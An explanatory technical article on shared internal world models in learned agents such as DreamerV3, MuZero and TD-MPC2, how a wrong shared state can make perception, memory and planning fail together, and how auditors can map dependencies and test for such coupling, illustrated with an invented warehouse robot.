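# Shared internal world models in learned agents and how to audit them

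## What a shared world model is

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that represents the current situation and predicts how the agent's actions will change it. A learned agent does both with neural networks trained on recorded experience, rather than with rules written by an engineer. Researchers build world models into robots, game-playing programs and driving systems so that these agents can compare possible actions without trying each one.

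Many of these agents keep a single internal vector, or a probability distribution over vectors, that several functions share. Perception updates this shared state, and memory, prediction and action selection read from it. An error in the state could therefore affect what the agent perceives, remembers and plans at the same time. Whether this happens in practice has to be tested, and an auditor testing for it needs to know how the agent forms the state, which functions read it and what training has pushed it to contain.

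The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, quoted by AP in 2026, called "world model" "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". It covers both a video generator that draws impossible flames and a physics engine that models combustion correctly. In the same article, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, described a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) divides a world model into two coupled parts. An encoder infers an internal representation from past observations and actions, and a dynamics model, or transition model, predicts how that representation will change under the next action. This definition doesn't require the internal state to resemble the physical one. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)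 treats the internal state as a learned summary of the agent's history, which can be judged adequate or inadequate only for a particular question.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls a world model explicit if one can query its transition function directly, and implicit if its predictive structure is contained in a representation or policy with no separate function to query. World models that arise without anyone building them in, including any inside agents built on language models, are implicit.

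The psychologist Kenneth Craik argued in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could test alternatives before acting on them. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) popularised the machine-learning version in *World Models*. Their agent had a vision network that compressed each video frame into a vector $z$, a recurrent network with a memory vector $h$ that predicted the next $z$, and a controller with 867 weights that received both vectors. In a car-racing game, the controller averaged 632 points when given only $z$ and 906 when also given $h$. They also trained a controller for a shooting game entirely inside a world model's predictions, then used it in the real game. In 2022 LeCun proposed an architecture built around a single world model. VentureBeat quotes his hypothesis that animals and humans have "only one world model engine", which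 they reconfigure for each task.

### One cycle of a Dreamer-type agent

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn by reinforcement, that is, from a numerical reward for what they do. At its core is the recurrent state-space model, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced for an earlier agent called PlaNet. It has lasted: Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, still describe it as a dominant architecture for agents that learn a model from images. For the third generation, DreamerV3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, write it as six equations (in the last three, $s_t$ stands for $h_t$ and $z_t$ together):

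$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) && \text{sequence model}\\
z_t &\sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) && \text{encoder}\\
\hat z_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t) && \text{dynamics predictor}\\
\hat r_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat r_t \mid s_t) && \text{reward predictor}\\
\hat c_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat c_t \mid s_t) && \text{continue predictor}\\
\hat x_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat x_t \mid s_t) && \text{decoder}
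\end{aligned}
$$

The subscript $t$ counts time steps. The observation at that step, such as a camera image, is $x_t$, and the previous action is $a_{t-1}$. The vector $h_t$ is the deterministic part of the state, so the recurrent network $f_\phi$ always computes the same $h_t$ from the same inputs. The stochastic part, $z_t$, is a random draw, which DreamerV3 takes from a set of discrete distributions. The reward is $r_t$, and $c_t$ is 1 while the episode continues and 0 once it ends. A hat marks a value that the model predicts. The sign $\sim$ means a random draw from the distribution on its right, and the vertical bar means "given". The letter $q$ denotes a distribution conditioned on the current observation, and $p$ denotes a predictive distribution. The symbol $\phi$ denotes the weights of all these networks, which are trained together.

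The pair $s_t = \{h_t, z_t\}$ is the shared state. The sequence model and the dynamics predictor form the transition model, since they predict the next state from the past alone.

After the agent acts, the sequence model computes $h_t$ from the previous state and the action. The dynamics predictor then uses $h_t$ to produce a distribution over $\hat z_t$. This gives the prior, the model's prediction of the state before the new image arrives. When the image arrives, the encoder combines it with $h_t$ to produce the distribution of $z_t$. This gives the posterior, which takes the observation into account. The agent uses the posterior state to predict reward and continuation and, during training, to reconstruct the image. A policy network, the actor, uses the same state to sample the next action, and the cycle repeats.

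The prior and posterior share $h_t$ and differ only in $z$. The image at step $t$ can therefore change $z_t$ immediately, but it affects the memory vector one step later, when the sequence model computes $h_{t+1}$.

In the PlaNet work, Hafner and colleagues compared the alternatives to splitting the state. A purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its inaccuracies. A purely stochastic model has trouble retaining information over many steps, because every step passes it through another random draw. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the split as $h$ carrying memory and $z$ capturing uncertainty.

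Training replays stored stretches of experience and adds up three losses. The prediction loss penalises errors in the reconstructed observation, the reward and the continuation flag. The other two losses act on the prior and the posterior:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t))\ \|\ p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)\\
\mathcal L_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\ \|\ \mathrm{sg}(p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)
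\end{aligned}
$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds the distribution inside it fixed while the other is trained. The dynamics loss, with weight 1, therefore pulls the prior towards the posterior, and the representation loss, with weight 0.1, pulls the posterior towards the prior. Both losses stop contributing gradients once the divergence falls below the floor of 1. The transition model learns to predict the encoder's output, and the encoder learns, under weaker pressure, to produce output that the transition model can predict. A Dreamer agent's expectations therefore have some influence on its perception.

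An imagined rollout is the same cycle without the images. It starts from a posterior state computed from stored experience. The actor picks an action, the sequence model updates $h$, and the next $z$ comes from the prior, because there is no observation to supply a posterior. The reward predictor estimates the reward, and the cycle repeats. DreamerV3 rolls out 16 steps this way, and a second network, the critic, estimates the reward beyond them. Berger and colleagues call this a prior rollout and contrast it with a posterior-informed rollout, in which every one-step prediction starts from a state that a real observation has just corrected.

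The actor learns from imagined rollouts, but in live operation it acts from the current state without looking ahead. A faulty transition model can therefore affect the agent's actions even though the agent does not use the model to choose them. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a policy can retain biases from imagined experience after it stops querying the model.

### Four designs compared

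DreamerV3 is one of several arrangements. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents MuZero, which isn't given the rules of any game and searches over moves inside its own learned state. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) presents an agent for continuous control, chiefly of simulated robots and bodies. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on recorded images and actions without any reward.

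| Design | Where information about the past sits | What training makes the model predict | How the agent picks an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | In $h$, which passes from step to step | The observation, reward, continuation and its own next $z$ | A trained actor reads the state |
| MuZero | In past observations, which the encoder reads again at every step | Reward, policy and value | Tree search over predicted states |
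| TD-MPC2 | In whatever the encoder's current input contains | Its own next representation, reward and value | Search over sampled action sequences, with help from a trained policy |
| LeWorldModel | In a short history of frame representations | Its own next representation | Search towards a goal image, added after training |

All four use a common learned representation for prediction and action selection, but they differ in what determines its content. DreamerV3 is trained to reconstruct its observations. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the representation, and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction.

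MuZero is trained by unrolling the model for five hypothetical steps and matching only its predictions of reward, policy and value (the expected future reward) to their targets. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the hidden state need not match the true state of the environment or allow the observation to be reconstructed. The hidden state keeps information about an object only to the extent that the object changes one of the three predictions. Wang and colleagues see this as a safety gap because two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable on which the safe action depends.

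TD-MPC2 sits between the two. Its loss has three terms, of which the first is the squared distance between the predicted next representation and the one that the encoder computes from the actual next observation. The others concern reward and value. Updates to the policy do not reach the world model, so the policy reads the state without shaping it. (Hansen and colleagues call their model "implicit", by which they mean that it has no decoder. In Oh's sense it is explicit, since one can query its transition function.)

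LeWorldModel keeps only the objective of predicting its own next representation. With that objective alone, the encoder could map every image to the same vector, which would make prediction perfect but the representation useless. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second term that pushes the representations to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. To act, the agent encodes a picture of the goal as $z_g$ and searches for the actions whose predicted final state $\hat z_H$, after $H$ steps, minimises $\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$. It carries out the first few actions, then plans again from a new observation.

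In experiments on pixel inputs, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel three frames of context. If an object left view four frames ago, these models receive no information about it unless the remaining frames carry some trace of it. DreamerV3 may retain the object in $h$ for much longer, depending on what its recurrent network has learned to keep. An auditor who finds that an agent has forgotten something should first check whether the agent's design could retain it.

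### Degrees of sharing

Two functions share a state when they take the same vector as input at the same time step. DreamerV3's reward predictor and actor both take the recurrent state $h_t$ as input, so if $h_t$ encodes the wrong position for an object, both receive the wrong position. Functions trained separately can still share a state. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the vision, memory and controller components one after another, but the controller took $z$ directly from the vision component and $h$ directly from the memory component.

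Sharing only an encoder is a weaker form of sharing. LeWorldModel uses one encoder for both the current frame and the goal image, producing a separate vector for each. If the encoder is insensitive to some colour, both vectors lose information about it, but glare in the current frame affects only that frame's vector.

A common encoder is one way to share weights. In the hybrid systems that Wang and colleagues describe, a model that predicts future states shares parameters with the policy. Prediction and action can then use the same weights even when they run on different inputs and share no state. A defect that training left in those weights can therefore appear in both, but a temporary error in one computation need not spread to the other.

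Some components share only training data. For example, a safety detector might have its own network and exchange no signals with the world model, but learn from the same recordings. If those recordings never showed a certain kind of object, both may miss it.

Real systems mix these. Berger and colleagues trained five extra transition predictors to see where they disagreed. The predictors are independent only in their weights, because one encoder produces the representations they all read and learn to predict. The label can also mislead in the case of LeCun's proposal. The slides of LeCun (2023) show perception, world model, short-term memory, cost and actor as separate modules. A single world-model engine differs from a single shared state, and a diagram alone can't establish which an agent has.

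### A warehouse robot

The following example and its numbers are invented. A robot moves loads between racks using one forward camera and a recurrent state-space model like Dreamer's, with a single shared state $\{h_t, z_t\}$. An actor network steers the robot, but at junctions the robot chooses its route by planning, as PlaNet did. It runs imagined rollouts along each open route, adds up the predicted rewards and takes the route with the highest total.

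A pallet stands at the entrance to aisle 3. While it is in the camera's view, the encoder gets direct evidence of it at every step, so the posterior $z_t$ can reflect its position. The sequence model incorporates that information into $h$ one step later.

Then the robot turns behind a rack. The camera now shows only shelving, which gives the encoder no information about the pallet, so whatever the robot retains about it has to come through $h$. After twenty steps, that information has passed through the sequence model twenty times. The pallet may also have moved, since people work in this warehouse. With a good transition model, most draws from the prior would therefore correspond to a pallet still in the aisle, and some to a clear aisle. Suppose the aisle is blocked in 80% of them. The state is a list of numbers, and no entry in $h$ or $z$ is labeled "pallet", so one would have to recover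 the 80% from those numbers.

At the next junction the robot can take aisle 3, which needs 40 seconds if the way is clear and 120 if the robot has to back out, or a detour of 70 seconds. Let reward fall in proportion to time, and let $p$ be the share of rollouts in which the pallet blocks the aisle. The expected time through aisle 3 is then

$$40(1-p) + 120p = 40 + 80p \ \text{seconds}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ this comes to 104 seconds, and the robot takes the detour. The choice changes once $p$ drops below 0.375. The rollouts receive no images, so all their information about the pallet comes from the state the robot held when it reached the junction.

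## Why one shared representation might make failures occur together

Suppose that by the time the warehouse robot reaches the junction, its state has lost most of the information about the pallet. The pallet blocks aisle 3 in only 10% of the imagined rollouts, but in 80% of such situations in reality. The planner calculates an expected time of 40 + 80 × 0.1 = 48 seconds through the aisle, which is less than the 70-second detour, so the robot drives in. The trip actually takes 40 + 80 × 0.8 = 104 seconds on average.

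Only the state was wrong. The transition model made sensible predictions from it, the reward predictor correctly assigned a high reward to a clear aisle, and the planner picked the route with the highest total predicted reward. An engineer who tested each of these functions separately on correct states would have found no errors.

The argument that failures occur together generalises this case. The sequence model carries a wrong state forward, so the error persists in memory. The transition model starts from the same state, so the error enters the predicted future. The reward predictor then scores that future using only a state derived from the wrong one. Neither it nor any other downstream function receives independent evidence that the aisle is blocked. People supervising the agent may not see the error either. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) points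 out that errors in latent dynamics reach the policy "without any human-legible intermediate representation".

New observations can interrupt this process by correcting the state, so coupling should be worst while an object is hidden. *Agentic World Modeling*, a 2026 survey, accordingly recommends short planning windows and frequent replanning with real feedback. A wrong state also may not harm every function that reads it, because the state is a long vector and a function that doesn't use the part encoding the pallet will work as before. How often functions fail together therefore depends on which parts of the state each one uses.

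### Common cause, propagation and masking

In a common-cause failure, one fault directly harms several functions. When the reward predictor and the actor read the same wrong pallet position from the state, both make errors without either passing its error to the other.

When a failure propagates, errors occur in order because one function's faulty output becomes the next function's input. The sequence model loses track of the pallet during the twenty steps it spends behind the rack, the rollouts start from the resulting state, and the planner picks the wrong route. The same bad state can both carry the memory error to the planner and be a common cause of errors in the reward predictor and the actor.

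Reliability engineers distinguish common-cause failures from cascading failures. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen cite a 1980 definition of common-cause failures by Smith and Watson that excludes cascading ones. They also split a shared cause into a root cause, the basic reason for the failure, and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several components to it. For the robot, the root cause might be a shortage of training recordings with long occlusions, and the coupling factor would be the shared state. Giving the planner its own state would remove that coupling factor but not the shortage. If both states were learned from the same recordings, those recordings would become the new coupling factor.

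In masking, one function compensates for another's fault. Suppose the robot's reward predictor overestimates the time needed in narrow aisles by 30 seconds. With the pallet missing from the state, the estimate for aisle 3 becomes 78 seconds instead of 48, and the robot correctly takes the detour because the two errors cancel. If an engineer corrects the reward predictor, the robot will start driving into blocked aisles, and the correction will appear to be the cause. Wang and colleagues describe a related case in which a runtime shield, a monitor that intercepts unsafe actions, prevents visible harm while the defect upstream goes undiagnosed. An auditor who looks only at behaviour would therefore undercount faults in the state.

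### From a wrong state to a wrong action

Wang and colleagues write the route from an initial fault to its consequences as a chain:

$$
\text{risk source} \to \text{state} \to \text{predicted futures} \to \text{estimated cost} \to \text{plan ranking} \to \text{action} \to \text{harm} \to \text{later data}
$$

Each arrow means that a change in one item can alter the next. The cost is the estimated safety cost of each candidate plan, so a wrong estimate can change the plans' ranking. The later data are the observations, memories and training data that the agent collects afterwards.

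In the robot example, time stands in for safety cost, and the risk source could be the shortage of long occlusions in the training data. The state stops representing the pallet, so the share of rollouts with a blocked aisle drops from 80% to 10% and the estimated time drops from 104 seconds to 48. Aisle 3 now ranks ahead of the detour, and the robot enters the aisle. If it meets the pallet, its log contains a useful correction. If a worker clears the aisle first, the log records a fast trip, and training on it may reinforce the error.

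A change early in the chain does not always reach the end. Suppose the state loses only some of the information, and the robot's estimate of the blocking probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The expected time through aisle 3 is then 80 seconds, and the robot still takes the detour. If the estimate falls to 0.3, the expected time is 64 seconds, and the robot takes the aisle. Wang and colleagues use the term "decision-critical error" only for an error that changes a safety-relevant relation, such as the ranking of the safest plans or the action selected. By this standard, a small error in the state near the threshold can matter more than a large one that changes no such relation.

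Later steps in the chain can also add errors. DreamerV3's reward predictor is trained on states corrected by real observations, and the states in an imagined rollout may be unlike any of those. The predicted reward may then be wrong even for the situation the model has imagined. Wang and colleagues cite Talvitie's work on this problem, in which a reward model has to evaluate erroneous states generated by a misspecified dynamics model.

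The survey by Wang and colleagues makes the case for coupling most directly in a table of architectures, which lists "Shared representations and data create common-mode failure" as a problem for hybrid systems. For latent state-space models such as Dreamer, the problem listed is instead that the state may compress or confuse information about hazards and be difficult to audit. The reasoning about common-mode failure also applies to any agent whose functions read one state, but the survey supports it with an argument rather than a measurement. Wang and colleagues describe sequences in which errors pass between stages as causal possibilities, and they found few direct tests that followed a long-lived memory error through to operation. They also conclude that no stage can check itself against all of its own blind spots, which applies equally to an alarm computed from the shared state.

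### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model, which Fleming introduced to reliability engineering in 1975, is a simple way to see how much a common cause could matter. Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect all the components together. The parameter $\beta$ is the fraction of its failures that affect all the components.

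Let two functions each fail with probability $p$. A common-cause failure has probability $\beta p$ and disables both. Each function also fails on its own with probability $(1-\beta)p$, and if these separate failures are independent, both occur with a probability equal to the square of that number. Leaving out a negligible overlap between the two routes, the probability that both functions fail is

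$$
P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 .
$$

With $p = 0.01$, the model gives these values:

| $\beta$ | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1× |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2× |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 11× |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 50× |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100× |

A small $\beta$ has a large effect because the first term, which covers common causes, is proportional to $p$, while the second is proportional to $p^2$. Common causes become the main source of joint failures once $\beta$ exceeds a threshold slightly below $p$, here about 0.0098. This threshold is lower when the individual functions are more reliable. Extra redundancy doesn't reduce the common-cause term. In the slides' examples, it is the same for a system that needs one of two channels to work as for one that needs two of three.

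The model assumes that the components are identical, that a common cause always disables all of them, and that the remaining failures are independent. Because $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, the model also cannot describe functions that tend to fail on different occasions.

Engineers set $\beta$ using expert judgement, a checklist or field data. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, has 37 questions and gives values of 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and the scores seem arbitrary. Even so, these checklists cover familiar kinds of hardware with decades of recorded failures.

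A learned agent fits the assumptions badly. Perception, memory and planning do different jobs, so "failure" needs a separate definition for each, and a wrong state may seriously impair one while barely affecting another. The value of $\beta$ would change with the situation, since the agent relies on memory more for a hidden pallet than for a visible one, and it could change again whenever engineers retrain the agent. Propagation also produces joint failures, so a $\beta$ calculated from joint failures would not separate propagation from common causes.

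The measurements would also take many trials: at $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, about 9,250 to expect ten joint failures, and more as the agent improved. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly argues that, at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions of software fail independently. For an agent with one shared state, the beta-factor model can therefore show the effect of a small amount of coupling, but it rarely gives a trustworthy estimate.

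### Separately built systems also fail together

The comparison with $\beta = 0$ makes the alternative look more reliable than it is, because systems with no common part don't fail independently either. The classic evidence is a 1986 paper by Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. That works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

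Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 output values for each input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

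Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed. The test statistic for the difference was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

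About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when numerical precision is limited. Others forgot that three points can lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In the preliminary analysis, the shared faults all involved programs from both universities. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes in them.

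Knight and Leveson were careful about the scope of their result, which concerned one application and programs of at most 1,004 lines and did not show that voting is useless. Some proponents of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

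Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used the same specification and accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages with a range of models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115.36 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting still reduced the mean number of failures from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups had no failures, so the others averaged about 416, more than a single program. Voting removed only the faults that programs didn't share. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, although Knight and Leveson had judged that none of the common faults in their own experiment came from it.

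These results weaken the argument for coupling in one respect, since separate networks might also have failed together. Joint failures in an agent therefore don't prove that the shared state caused them. Variation in difficulty alone can produce the correlation. Suppose two separate functions each fail in 0.1% of easy situations and 9.1% of hard ones, and one situation in ten is hard. Each then fails 1% of the time overall. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of situation, they fail together with probability 0.00083, about eight times the 0.0001 expected if they were independent overall. An auditor applying the beta-factor formula would infer a $\beta$ of about 0.07 even though there is no common component.

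In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) try to limit this distortion by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately. They compared programs from twelve language models on 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs achieved 0.44 of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 0.3 when all the programs came from the same model. Failures were therefore still correlated after the tests were separated, and more so among programs from the same model, as the coupling argument predicts. This evidence is indirect, because the programs all did the same job, whereas perception, memory and planning in an agent do different ones.

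### Contradictory modules and one place to look

Separate representations can also cause failures. If the robot had one network for detecting obstacles and another, with its own map, for choosing routes, the detector could correctly place the pallet in aisle 3 while the map showed the aisle as clear. The robot would then drive into a pallet it had already detected. With one shared state, a correct observation becomes available to every function at once. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that integration may improve coherence over long horizons.

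*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026), a benchmark of 23 world models, suggests what goes wrong when coherence is missing. It argues that a world model has to combine camera movement, object displacement and the effects of events in one shared state. The tested models could produce readable images and plausible motion, yet fail to bring a hidden object back into view, or bring it back in the wrong place or condition. Visual plausibility, the ability to show the object again and the correctness of its state did not vary together in any of the models. The paper calls these "coupling failures", meaning failures to tie things together rather than failures that occur together. The result is also a reason not to assume that a model's abilities all succeed or fail together. But it concerns generated images, and an agent's choice of action may depend on its state in other ways.

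Contradictory outputs can reveal an error if something checks for them. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose slat and flap control ran two different programs and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red when the programs disagreed. Both systems needed a safe response to fall back on, which a warehouse robot often has because it can stop. This kind of check can still catch two programs that fail on the same input, provided their wrong outputs differ. Functions that read the same wrong state may agree perfectly, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

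A shared state can also help an auditor, who can examine one vector instead of finding the pallet in three separate representations and checking that they agree. Correcting that vector can improve memory, prediction and route choice together. But this helps only if the auditor can find the pallet in the vector. Parmar observes that latent states are harder to audit because they have no direct physical interpretation, and Wang and colleagues add that close integration blurs the boundaries between representation, prediction, evaluation and action.

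### Observations that would distinguish coupling from its absence

To separate the effect of the shared representation from that of shared difficulty, an auditor can compare failures among equally hard situations, such as those with the same time behind the rack and the same amount of traffic. If memory and planning still fail together at a rate above the product of their individual failure rates, the measured difficulty doesn't fully explain the joint failures. Comparing the agent with a control that has separate representations, but the same training data and similar individual failure rates, would show how much of the excess comes from sharing the state.

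Changing the state directly gives a sharper test. The auditor leaves the camera images as they are and alters only the information about the pallet, an experiment that researchers can carry out on learned agents. The two hypotheses then predict different results:

| Change to the robot | If the functions are coupled through the state | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pallet from the state | The remembered position, predicted future and route estimate all shift as if the aisle were clear, with the estimate moving from 104 seconds towards 48 | One function changes and the others keep their earlier outputs |
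| Restore the correct state after a joint failure | Memory and planning both recover | At least one keeps failing because it has a fault of its own |
| Make an unrelated change of the same size | The pallet's position and the route stay the same | The outputs may change just as much, so general damage could explain the first result |

Correcting one function's output helps show whether an error spread from that function to another or whether both errors had a common cause. If the planner recovers when given a correct memory output, the error had spread from memory. If the planner still fails, either both errors come from a shared upstream state or the planner has a separate fault, and correcting the upstream state can show which. The distinction matters for attribution because Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage that went wrong.

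When a failure is masked, the pallet is missing from the state but the robot still chooses the right route. The auditor can test for masking by removing the suspected compensating error, such as the 30 seconds that the reward predictor adds in narrow aisles. If the robot then enters the blocked aisle, its earlier success depended on that error. If it still takes the detour, either something else is compensating or the planner gets information about the pallet from another source.

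## Mapping what is shared and fixing the audit question

Removing the pallet from the robot's state tests for coupling only if the auditor knows which components read that state and whether any of them has another source of information. An audit therefore starts with a dependency map, which lists every component that reads or writes the shared state, the form in which each receives it, and every route by which information can bypass the shared state. The auditor then decides exactly which question to answer before running any test.

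### The dependency map

For the warehouse robot, most of the map follows from the equations of its recurrent state-space model and the code that calls them:

| Component | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The camera image and $h_t$ | The posterior $z_t$ |
| Sequence model | The previous state and action, with $z$ from the posterior in live operation and from the prior in a rollout | $h_t$ |
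| Dynamics predictor | $h_t$ alone | The prior, which supplies $z_t$ in rollouts |
| Actor | Posterior states in live operation, predicted states in imagined training | An action, which enters $h$ one step later |
| Reward and continue predictors | Posterior states in training, predicted states in rollouts | Nothing in the state |
| Decoder and critic | States, during training only | Nothing in the state |
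| Route planner | Predicted rewards | A route, which determines later actions and images |

Two components that both read "the state" can receive different inputs. The planner averages over many draws from the prior, so its estimate reflects an 80% chance that the aisle is blocked. The actor receives one draw per step. If that draw alone determines whether the pallet appears in the actor's input, the actor steers as though the aisle were clear on about one step in five. An auditor who didn't know this might mistake the difference between actor and planner for a fault.

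Bypass routes rarely appear in the equations. Suppose the robot also has a laser scanner wired directly to its brakes, and a fleet server that sends the planner a list of blocked aisles. If the server has reported the pallet, deleting the pallet from the state will not change the planned path, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the planner ignores the state. The auditor can look for bypasses by holding the state fixed and changing one other input at a time. If a component's output changes, it is getting information from somewhere other than the state.

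Information can also bypass the state by way of the agent's surroundings. A robot that swerves left on seeing a pallet will later be further left, so its present camera image contains information about the pallet even if the memory vector has none. To exclude this, the auditor has to start the runs being compared from the same position and heading.

### One interface for several architectures

Drawing such a map separately for each architecture makes agents hard to compare. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format in an open-source library called WorldModelLens. Every model must supply four methods: one encodes an observation and returns both posterior and prior, one advances the state, one provides an initial state, and one draws a sample. A decoder, a reward predictor, a continue predictor, an actor and a critic are optional. Whoever connects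 a model to the library declares which of these it has.

DreamerV3 has all five, PlaNet has a decoder and a reward predictor, and TD-MPC2 has a reward predictor, an actor and a critic. I-JEPA, which learns to predict the representations of masked image patches, has none.

Once a model fits this format, an auditor can run the same analysis code on it as on any other, so a difference between DreamerV3 and PlaNet is less likely to come from the scripts. The code can record the internal state at a named point and time step, overwrite it, replay the rest of the trajectory, or start an imagined rollout from it. It can also compute surprise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior. Computing it this way requires two distributions, but TD-MPC2 predicts a single vector, so someone still has to decide what surprise means for that model.

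The declared list of components isn't a dependency map. The library's format lets optional components take only the two parts of the state as input, so it can't record that an actor also receives the camera image directly. The evidence for the library is also early. Challagundla and colleagues describe it as alpha software, and some of its adapters re-implement an architecture instead of loading the original trained weights. They demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, which has neither actions nor a reward, and comparisons across architectures are still in progress. In provisional measurements, the inactive monitoring layer raised the time per step from 202.5 to 227.4 milliseconds, and recording every activation raised it to 1,360.4 milliseconds.

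The I-JEPA demonstration gives a reason not to base a map of what is shared on attention weights, which are a poor guide to what a component depends on. Challagundla and colleagues ranked image patches by how much attention the predictor gave them, and again by how much each contributed to the prediction according to a gradient-based measure. The two rankings showed even modest agreement in only one of four layers.

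### Fixing the query, horizon, support and thresholds

The audit query for the robot is the distance to the hidden pallet ten steps ahead. To make this precise, the auditor defines it as the distance in metres from the robot's front edge to the nearest face of the pallet, after ten specified actions, when the pallet has been out of view for at least five steps. Ten steps is within the length of the 16-step imagined rollouts that DreamerV3 uses in training.

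The support combines ordinary routes, taken from the robot's normal work, with randomly chosen actions, carried out in a closed test area. If the robot has five possible actions, there are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, ten-step sequences. A few hundred random trials cover only a small fraction of these, but they include many combinations that normal work never produces.

Suppose the auditor allows at most 10% of predictions to miss by more than half a metre on ordinary routes, and at most 10% to miss by more than a metre on random actions. The auditor should base these limits on a decision that depends on the predictions, such as whether the robot has enough room to turn around. The model must also beat a baseline that leaves the pallet where the robot last saw it and corrects only for the robot's own movement. Otherwise a model could pass just because most pallets stay put.

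The plan should also state the number of trials. With 100 independent trials and a limit of ten misses, a model whose true miss rate is 15% still passes about one audit in ten. With 400 trials and a limit of 40, it passes less than 1% of the time.

The auditor sets all of this in advance because many versions of the question are defensible. If someone tries 20 combinations of quantity, horizon and route, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

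### Models of the environment, the agent and both together

If the robot always takes the detour when it remembers a pallet, it may always be about 12 metres away ten steps later. On ordinary routes, a state that encoded only "about to take the detour" could therefore predict the distance correctly. The prediction would be wrong if the auditor made the robot drive straight on.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, separate the kinds of model that this example mixes up:

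| Model of | What it predicts | A question about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Observations, given any future actions | How far away will the pallet be if the robot carries out these ten actions? |
| The agent | Actions, given any future observations | Which way will the robot turn if the camera shows a clear aisle? |
| Both together | The actions and observations that this agent and environment produce | How far away will the pallet be after ten more steps of normal work? |

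In each case, two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions. Since the models predict different things, a state that suffices for one can be too coarse for another.

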